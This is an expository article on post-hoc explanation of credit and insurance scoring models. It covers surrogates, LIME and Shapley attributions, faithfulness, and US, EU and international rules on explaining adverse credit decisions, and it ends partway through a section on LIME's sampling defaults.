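# Explaining regulated machine-learning models after the fact: local surrogates and global rule extraction

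## What it means to explain a model after it has been built

A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a machine-learning model behaves, produced after training and without changing the model. Banks, insurers and other regulated firms need such accounts because some of the models they use to judge loan applicants or price insurance are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. These are called black-box models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term to models whose owners keep them secret, but disclosing a secret model would not make it any less complex. The usual way to explain a black-box model is to fit a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to its outputs and read the surrogate instead.

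### Scorecards and black-box models

Lenders had scorecards, which are readable models in the form of a table of points, long before they had complex models. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, give a small example with two characteristics, monthly income and the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late. An applicant with an income of 4,000 and one late payment gets −3 and −13 points, a total of −16. An applicant with an income of 8,000 and no late payments gets 3 and 8, a total of 11. The totals differ by 27 points, of which 21 come from the late payment and 6 from income. Anyone with the table can compare any two applicants this way, and the answer is exact.

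Most scorecards are based on a logistic regression, which works in log-odds. If the probability of default is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which new information raises an applicant's probability of default from 10% to 20%. The applicant's odds of default go from 1/9 to 1/4, which is 2.25 times as high, so the log-odds increase by 0.81. In a logistic regression, the contributions of the characteristics add up on this scale, so a lender can turn them into points.

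The drawback of this simplicity is that a category has the same value for every applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that in a conventional scorecard, card utilisation of 85% (the share of the credit limit in use) has the same value in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. Gradient-boosted trees do not have this restriction. They are a sum of many small decision trees, added one at a time during training, each reducing the error that the earlier ones left. A tree can split on utilisation and then on length of history, so the effect of utilisation can differ between applicants. A person can read any one tree, but according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), it is hard to gauge what a single input contributed because each tree may use several inputs and the prediction combines all the trees.

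Neural networks are even harder to explain. They pass inputs through layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions, building intermediate features that nobody specified in advance. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) conclude that no one can definitively trace a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs, because thousands of parameters interact. Publishing every parameter would not make the output traceable.

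### A model with four factors

A very small model is enough to show the difficulty. Four adverse factors raise an applicant's log-odds of default:

| Adverse factor | Added to the log-odds | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4, but only together with high card utilisation | 30% |
| High card utilisation | (the same 4, shared with short credit history) | 40% |
| Delinquency | 3 | 20% |
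| Many recent inquiries | 2.5 | 25% |

The weights come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). The paper's example has no numerical cut-off or frequencies, so the ones used here are illustrative. We assume that the lender declines an applicant when the total added to the log-odds exceeds 3.5, and that the four factors occur independently at the rates in the table. The weights are large. Adding 4 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 55, which would raise an applicant's chance of default from 1% to about 36%.

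The lender declines the 12% of applicants who have both a short history and high utilisation. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Neither is enough alone for a decline, but the 5% of applicants who have both reach 5.5, so the lender declines them too. Because 0.6% of applicants have all four factors and so fall into both groups, the lender declines 16.4% in total.

No scorecard can reproduce these decisions, whatever points and cut-off it uses. The lender declines an applicant with short history and high utilisation, and another with delinquency and inquiries. The points for each pair would have to exceed the cut-off, so the four factors together would have to exceed twice the cut-off. But the lender approves an applicant with short history and delinquency, and another with high utilisation and inquiries. Each of those pairs would have to stay at or below the cut-off, so the same four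 factors together could not exceed twice the cut-off, which contradicts the first result. A single interaction between two inputs is enough to prevent a points table from reproducing the model, and a real boosted model may contain a great many. The model's validator, who independently judges whether it is sound for its use, also has no table of weights to start from.

### Local and global surrogates

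A surrogate is meant to describe the black-box model, so it learns from the model's outputs, not from whether borrowers later repaid their loans. If the model wrongly turns down a group of reliable borrowers, a good surrogate reproduces that mistake.

Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, divide post-hoc methods into local ones, which give the reasons for one decision, and global ones, which describe the overall logic of the model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for building a local surrogate, fits a weighted linear model to altered copies of a single case. Suppose an applicant to the four-factor lender has a delinquency and many inquiries, but neither of the other two factors. A linear explanation with a weight of 3 on delinquency and 2.5 on inquiries is exact for this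 applicant, because removing either factor, or both, changes the log-odds by those amounts. The explanation gives no weight to credit history or utilisation, since changing either one alone would make no difference for this applicant. Yet those two factors account for almost three quarters of the lender's refusals.

Global rule extraction instead produces a decision tree or a set of rules that approximates the black-box model over all its inputs. For the four-factor lender, the result could be "decline if history is short and utilisation is high, or if there is a delinquency and many inquiries". This rule matches every decision but omits the log-odds. An applicant with short history and high utilisation is only 0.5 over the cut-off, and one with a delinquency and many inquiries is 2.0 over, but the rule treats them alike.

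Pérez-Cruz and colleagues see global explanation as mainly for developers, validators and regulators, and local explanation as mainly for customers asking about their own case. It is hard to serve both groups with one explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, observes that a global surrogate that was right everywhere would also be right for each applicant, but that finding one simple enough to read remains a challenge when the model is complex. A local explanation cannot replace a global one, because an account that fits one applicant may not fit the next.

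### From rule extraction to LIME

The global approach is the older one. Researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks by the late 1980s, and *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, December 1995) reviewed their work. Many of the early methods looked inside the network and depended on how it was built or trained. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) offered a more general technique for extracting if-then rules. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) went further with TREPAN, an algorithm that only queries the network and grows a decision tree from its outputs, so it could work on other opaque models as well. *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens,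 Setiono and colleagues, 2003) was an early application to lending decisions. A related paper, *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction*, compared four extraction methods, including TREPAN, on three real credit-scoring data sets.

LIME shifted the target of explanation from the whole model to a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues cited Craven and Shavlik among earlier attempts to learn a readable model from another model's predictions. They objected that such models approximate the original globally and therefore struggle to be right about any particular case, and argued that approximating the model near one case was much more feasible. LIME still treated the model as a black box to query, so it applied equally to text, images and tables. The other widely used local method is Shapley attribution, whose best-known form in machine learning,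 SHAP, appeared a year later. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, found that UK financial firms used SHAP and measures of feature importance most.

### Attributions

An attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input, that measure how much each input contributed to one output. LIME's weights can serve as attributions. Shapley attribution does not assume that the model is linear, even locally. It starts from a reference applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the values of the applicant in question, and records how much the output changes at each step. The result depends on the order of the switches, so the method repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's changes.

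Suppose the four-factor lender turns down an applicant with short history and high utilisation, and the reference applicant has no adverse factors. Whichever of the two factors is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 4, so each averages 2 across the two orders. Delinquency and inquiries don't interact with other factors, so an applicant with all four gets 2 for history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, which sum to the full 9.5.

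The equal split does not show whether correcting one factor would help the applicant. Another lender's model might add 4 if *either* history is short or utilisation is high, and no more if both are true. Whichever factor goes in first then gets the 4 and the other gets nothing, so the average is again 2 each. But correcting one of the two factors removes the whole penalty under the four-factor model and none of it under this one. Shanklin and colleagues raise both situations when they ask which factors a lender should report as its main reasons for a refusal.

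The attributions also depend on the reference used to fill in a missing input. When the reference is a clean record, short history and high utilisation each get 2. When it is the values found across all applicants, the same applicant gets 1.96 for short history and 1.56 for high utilisation. High utilisation gets less because it is more common, so having it departs less from the average. Neither pair of numbers is a mistake, because they compare the applicant with different people.

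### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with those of the black-box model on a stated set of cases, and it can differ from one set to another. A one-line rule for the four-factor lender, "decline if history is short and utilisation is high", agrees with the model on 95.6% of all applicants but on only 73% of those the lender declines.

A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still misrepresent how a model makes decisions. Suppose that in the lender's records the applicants with short credit histories are exactly those under 25, and that the model does not use age. A surrogate fitted to the whole record, including age, might produce the rule "decline if the applicant is under 25 and utilisation is high, or if there is a delinquency and many inquiries". This rule matches every decision in the records, so its fidelity is 100%. But changing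 an applicant's age would not affect the model's output and could reverse the surrogate's. If a 45-year-old who had recently moved to the country applied with a short history and a heavily used card, the model would decline and the surrogate would approve. Measures of agreement cannot detect this error unless the test data include such an applicant.

The surrogate lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The rule about under-25s is plausible because a loan officer could easily believe that young borrowers with heavily used cards are a risk. The officer could then come away with a false belief about what the lender's model does.

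Rudin argues that this has already happened outside lending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Because their model depended on race, they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that on many real tasks several models perform almost identically while relying on different inputs. Fidelity is a valid test of faithfulness only under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and the rule about under-25s is a counterexample to that assumption.

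Asking people to judge explanations does not solve the problem, because they can judge only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when it highlighted meaningful words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had no connection to how the classifier worked. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they describe the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

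Rudin agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that an explanation simpler than the model cannot capture everything the model does. Rudin argues that an explanation that is wrong for a tenth of cases cannot be trusted for any case, because nobody knows which cases it gets wrong, and that high-stakes decisions should rest on models simple enough to explain themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that such a model is readable also needs testing, and that no method is likely to be strictly faithful. They would instead measure degrees of faithfulness for a particular model or a particular region of its inputs. On that view, a lender might have good reason to rely on an explanation for applicants with long credit files but not for those with short ones, provided it could tell where the explanation was faithful.

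## Finding out what regulators require to be explained

The accuracy an explanation needs depends on who is entitled to it and what it must contain. A US lender must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, while its validators need to know whether the model as a whole is sound. European law gives people further rights to information about automated decisions. Some of these duties are law, and others come from supervisory guidance that a bank can depart from without automatically facing a penalty.

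### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first prohibited US lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and strengthened the duty to give reasons to people refused credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, its adverse action notice must include either the reasons or instructions for requesting them. If the applicant requests the reasons within 60 days of the notice, the lender must provide them within 30 days of receiving the request.

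Small businesses have nearly the same rights as consumers. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing. A lender that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous year may give notice orally.

The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. A lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score, which could be true of everyone it turns down. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this section, contains four comments that bear directly on black-box models:

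- **Comment 9(b)(2)-2:** the reasons must relate to, and accurately describe, the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- **Comment 9(b)(2)-3:** the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- **Comment 9(b)(2)-4:** if a credit scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons must relate only to factors scored in that system. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The example is "age of automobile".
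- **Comment 9(b)(2)-5:** the lender may choose its method for selecting reasons. It may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

Comments 2 and 4 together in effect require the stated reasons to be faithful to the model. The surrogate in the previous section that replaced short credit history with "under 25" matched every decision in the lender's records. If the lender took its reasons from that surrogate, it would give "age" as a reason for some refusals, even though the model had never used age. The notice would be false and would suggest that the lender had relied on a characteristic that ECOA protects.

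Comment 3, however, makes the lender's task easier, because a notice must name the factors but need not give their weights or even the direction of their effect. A local explanation with somewhat inaccurate weights could therefore still produce a correct notice, provided it identified the right principal factors. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the official interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

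The two methods in comment 5 fit a scorecard, in which every factor has its own points. They are harder to apply to the four-factor lender, because short history and high utilisation count only in combination. According to regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020), the CFPB noted that these methods were examples from 1982 and that their application to current AI models might be uncertain. The comment still offers the same two examples.

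An explanation of the model does not always explain the decision. A LIME explanation of the model's score, for example, is irrelevant to a refusal that the model did not cause. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model had considered the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer decides, the reasons must come from both stages. Some lenders also refuse applications automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and must then disclose that fact.

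A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in taking adverse action to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The CFPB states that disclosing these factors does not satisfy the ECOA duty. They explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's model.

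### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed black-box models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. It concluded that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Lenders could not use an algorithm that prevented them from giving such reasons, or defend a violation by saying that they did not understand their own methods.

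In a note to the circular, the CFPB observed that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which might not be possible for less interpretable models. The circular did not prescribe a test or a minimum level of fidelity. Citing court decisions and a Senate report, it said that the notices discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and that they help applicants improve their credit record or correct an error. An applicant given the wrong reason might spend months correcting something that had no effect on the model's output.

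The second circular, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the following April (CFPB, 2024), concerned the wording of reasons. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the closest item when it did not match the actual reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

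This is a problem for anyone who groups inputs before explaining a model. Combining twenty spending variables into one called "purchasing history" makes an explanation shorter and perhaps more stable, but the reason it gives may be too broad for a notice.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency said it would now issue guidance only when necessary and when it would reduce compliance burdens, and that it planned to limit its own enforcement to what statutes required. It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, and noted that state attorneys general and other federal regulators have their own enforcement powers.

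The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which already contained much of the circulars' content. The requirement to describe the actual factors accurately is in the official comments, and the warning about ticking the nearest reason on the checklist is in an appendix. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explicit position on post-hoc explanations and on models too complex to explain. A lender still needs some evidence that its stated reasons are accurate, and if those reasons come from a surrogate, it can hardly get that evidence without testing the surrogate.

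### The end of the effects test

Regulation B changed more substantially in April 2026. Until then, it indicated that a lender could violate ECOA through a policy that was neutral on its face but disproportionately harmed a protected group without a legitimate business justification. This was called the "effects test", or disparate impact. For example, if the four-factor lender's rule about short credit histories excluded mostly people born abroad, those applicants might have challenged it without showing that the lender intended to exclude them.

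The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test. The agency argued that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and has no language about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on effects. Opponents replied that the Act's text and legislative history supported the test, and that it had become more important as lenders adopted complex AI models. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Lenders still may not use a neutral factor as a deliberate proxy for a protected characteristic.

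The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups, but it did not change the section on adverse action notices. Under an amended comment on those programmes, lenders must still notify the applicants they reject.

The effects test never entitled an applicant to an explanation, but it gave lenders a reason to study which inputs drove refusals across whole groups of applicants, and a global explanation could help with that. That reason is now weaker under ECOA, but it remains for mortgages because the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Lenders may also want to check whether a neutral input is acting as a proxy before someone accuses them of choosing it on purpose.

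The rule is also being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed on 29 October 2026. Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second such case. The plaintiffs want to restore the effects test and the other two protections. They do not contest the duty to give reasons, so lenders would have to send adverse action notices whichever side won.

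### Model risk guidance for US banks

Banks also have to consider whether a model is fit for use. From 2011, the main US guidance on this was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

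This guidance defines model risk as the possibility of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The risk depends on the model itself, including its complexity, assumptions and data, and on how much the bank relies on it and for what purpose. The agencies expect more rigorous oversight of the models that matter most. They also call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with the knowledge to find faults, the independence to be objective, and the standing in the bank to get things changed.

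Validators can use explanations to assess conceptual soundness, which means judging whether a model's design makes sense. For a scorecard, they can examine the theory and the choice of variables directly. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies recognise that this may be less practical for some models, and mention alternatives such as interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models. They don't define interpretability measures or name any, so a bank could propose extracted rules, Shapley attributions or something else. Its validators would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

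Benchmarking can also involve a second, simpler model, but that model serves a different purpose from a surrogate. A bank might train a scorecard on real repayment records and compare its predictions with those of the black-box model. A large disagreement would prompt the bank to investigate both. A validator wants a surrogate, however, to agree with the black-box model even where the black-box model is wrong. The guidance treats comparison with real-world results as a separate part of validation, called outcomes analysis. Neither a local nor a global explanation can replace this analysis, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that predicts badly.

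The guidance applies to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative (producing text or other content) nor agentic (carrying out tasks with some autonomy). This would include the boosted trees and neural networks that lenders use to score applicants. A footnote says generative and agentic AI are excluded because they are new and changing quickly. Banks must work out suitable controls for these themselves. The definition of a model also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical theory behind it. A bank would find it hard to claim that exception for rules extracted from a neural network, since a statistical procedure produced them.

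SR 26-2 does not set enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. A faulty explanation might therefore only weaken the case for the model in a validation report, while the same explanation in an adverse action notice could put the lender in breach of Regulation B.

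### European rights to an explanation

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes partly from data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer was not creditworthy enough.

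The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a person could not readily understand either. The Court suggested that the company might instead show how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

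The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, much as comment 2 does in the United States, but the content of the explanation differs. Suppose the four-factor lender refuses someone with a short history and high utilisation. A US notice could list only "length of credit history" and "credit utilisation". Under the Court's suggestion, a European lender might add that it would have approved the application if utilisation had been lower. Attributions of 2 for each factor would not establish that, as the previous section showed. The lender would have to lower the utilisation input and rerun the model.

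The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two further provisions on explanation for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect fraud, and those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Article 13 requires the supplier of a system to make it transparent enough for the firm using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations. This information is mostly about the system as a whole. Under Article 86, a person who is significantly affected by a decision and considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the firm for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide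 it, so it may add little in cases that the GDPR covers. It could matter more when a person makes the final decision with the help of a score, since the GDPR right mainly covers fully automated decisions.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender should take its compliance date from the amended Act, since older summaries often give only the original date. The GDPR right does not depend on this timetable.

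### Guidance from international supervisors

The previous section cited Pérez-Cruz and colleagues on who needs global explanations and who needs local ones. Their paper, published in September 2025 by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, reviews guidelines on model risk from five countries. Many of the guidelines never mention explainability but imply it, because directors are expected to understand the models and validators to judge their soundness. The guidelines also rate models by risk, and more complex models get higher ratings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a bank therefore most needs to explain the models that are hardest to explain.

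National supervisors differ on how much a bank must understand about a model that it buys. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and says a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. The question affects many firms, because half of the respondents to a 2024 UK survey reported that relying on third-party models left them with only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

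Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques. An explanation may not represent the model's actual decision, and a small change in the input may change the explanation drastically. It may not hold for a wider population. A misleading explanation can look plausible, and there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Without such a measure, a supervisor cannot simply set a minimum score that every explanation must reach, which makes the other problems harder to manage.

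In support of this list, the paper cites a 2022 study by Bordt and colleagues, who argue that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have conflicting interests. Several explanations may fit the same decision, and the person giving one can choose among them. In a credit refusal, which can be such a setting, the lender chooses the method and the reference applicant, and the rejected applicant usually can't query the model to check the explanation.

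The authors nevertheless do not want regulators to ban every model that falls short of full explainability. Firms could use several techniques together and set standards for each use, so that a model deciding on mortgages would have to meet a higher standard than one sorting internal documents. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performed. If the improvement was clear and significant, and the gap in explainability was limited, a supervisor might allow the model with these safeguards:

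- frequent tests of whether its outputs are stable and repeatable, including tests by third parties
- continuous monitoring, stronger controls on data, and human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if a serious flaw appears

One proposal is to allow complex AI in bank capital models only for certain types of risk, or to limit how far it can reduce the capital a bank must hold.

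These safeguards reduce the harm a poorly understood model can do, but they do not produce reasons for declining an applicant. A US lender could adopt all of them and still be unable to write an accurate adverse action notice. The case for an exception also depends on complex models performing better, but the paper cites a finding by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. Rudin makes a similar argument for using inherently interpretable models.

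Insurance supervisors have been more specific about techniques. A July 2025 paper on AI from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, recommends that supervisors require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially when those outcomes materially affect customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer might be allowed to deploy a complex system only alongside tools such as LIME or Shapley values, while recognising their limitations. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, it could consider a simpler model. It could also make decisions with a traditional model and use the complex one only to challenge or refine that model.

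The insurance paper also gives an example explanation for a customer, in which driving history has a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These percentages are less definite than they look because, as with the four-factor lender, the size of each Shapley attribution depends on which reference customer the insurer chooses.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the 2023 draft of E-23, the guideline on model risk from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. Under the draft, validators were expected to make sure that relevant stakeholders could understand a model. The Office published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, warned in 2024 that complex and poorly explained AI could increase model risk at firms with weak governance.

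### Matching explanations to duties

The table shows which type of explanation best fits each duty. Any particular explanation of that type would still have to be accurate enough for its purpose.

| Duty or guidance | Who receives the explanation | Type that fits | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B: principal reasons for adverse action | The applicant or account holder | Local | Binding |
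| Fair Credit Reporting Act: key factors in a credit score | The consumer | Local, but for the credit score only | Binding |
| ECOA and Regulation B: ban on discrimination | Nobody is entitled to one | Neither, though a global explanation may help to find proxies | Binding; the effects test ended in July 2026 |
| SR 26-2: conceptual soundness | The bank's validators | Global | Not enforceable |
| SR 26-2: outcomes analysis | The bank's validators | Neither; the bank compares outputs with real results | Not enforceable |
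| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as interpreted in C-203/22 | The person whose data the firm used | Local | Binding |
| AI Act Article 13 | The firm using the system | Mainly global | Binding from the date that applies to high-risk systems |
| AI Act Article 86 | The person affected by the decision | Local | Binding, where other EU law gives no such right |
| Insurance supervisors' 2025 paper | Customers, auditors and supervisors | Local for customers; both for auditors and supervisors | Guidance |
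| Canada's E-23 | Stakeholders in the model, including validators | Mainly global | Supervisory guideline, effective May 2027 |

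## Building a local explanation with LIME

Most of the binding duties in the previous section require an explanation of a single decision. LIME produces one by fitting a linear model to the black-box model's outputs for altered copies of the applicant's record. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the method as a minimisation, in which "argmin" means the surrogate g that makes the expression after it as small as possible:

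ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the case to explain, and ξ(x) is the explanation.
- f is the black-box model, and f(z) is its output for an altered copy z. The sum Σ runs over all the copies.
- z′ is the same copy in simplified form, a row of ones and zeros with a one for each feature that the copy shares with x.
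- G is a family of readable models, and g is a member of it. A linear g has the form w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ and so on, where w₀ is a constant and the other w's are the weights.
- L is the loss, which is the total squared gap between surrogate and model after each copy's gap has been multiplied by πₓ(z).
- πₓ(z) is the closeness weight. It equals 1 for an exact copy and falls towards zero as the distance D(x, z) grows. The kernel width σ sets how fast it falls.
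- Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights, which amounts to a limit of K features.

The formula leaves many choices to the user. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list the type of surrogate, the kernel width, the distance measure and the method of altering the case among the choices that can make an explanation unfaithful or unstable. Many lenders will rely on the defaults in the public software package lime, so those defaults matter as much as the formula.

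### Recoding the case into simple features

A category such as "tenant" becomes a feature that equals one when a copy shares the applicant's value and zero otherwise. By default, the package divides each numerical input into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training records. Card utilisation of 85% might then become "utilisation above 62%".

Bins give the reader a range instead of a bare variable name. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that two applicants in the same bin on every input also get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the copies. A small change in income therefore usually has no effect, but one that crosses the edge of a bin can change the explanation abruptly. The package also offers ten bins, bins whose edges depend on the training labels, or no bins. With narrower bins, the explanation reflects an applicant's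 exact values more closely, but each bin contains fewer training records.

The number of bins can even make LIME give an important input almost no weight. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that an input's weight is proportional to the difference between its average value in the applicant's bin and its average across the other bins. If there are five equal bins and the applicant is in the middle one, that difference is close to zero. In an experiment with ten inputs, they switched from four bins to five, and every weight dropped to nearly zero for the same model and case.

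### Generating altered copies

The package draws 5,000 copies by default. For each numerical input, it picks one of the four bins at random, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. A copy therefore has a one in four chance of staying in the applicant's bin on any numerical input. For each categorical input, the package draws values with the same frequency as they occur in the training data.

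LIME draws each input independently, even if two inputs are closely related. Some of the copies it generates will describe people who cannot exist, such as a 22-year-old with a 20-year credit history, and the model's output for them may be erratic because its training data included no such people.

Independent draws would also help LIME avoid the mistake of the "under 25" surrogate in the first section. The samples would include older applicants with short histories, so LIME could detect that age makes no difference to the model's output. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that an input the model does not use gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

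If numerical features are not binned, the package can centre its draws for them on the average of the training data or on the applicant. *Meaningful Insights* (Visani, 2023), a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with the credit bureau Crif, compares the two. Centring on the average covers a broad range of inputs and does not require deciding how large the applicant's neighbourhood is, but an unusual applicant gets few nearby copies. Centring on the applicant gives more relevant copies, though some may have values outside the range of the original data. A variant called DLIME uses only real records. Visani objects that there may be too few of these near the applicant to fit a reliable model, especially at the edges of the data.

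Some evidence supports drawing copies close to the case. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, compared LIME with LEMON, which also fits a linear surrogate but takes its copies from a ball around the case. They used five data sets (one on credit), three types of model and six kernel widths, and LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's on average. They measured the error on points from the same kind of ball, which favours LEMON because it trained there, but a lender that wants to know how the model behaves near one applicant would want to test the surrogate there too.

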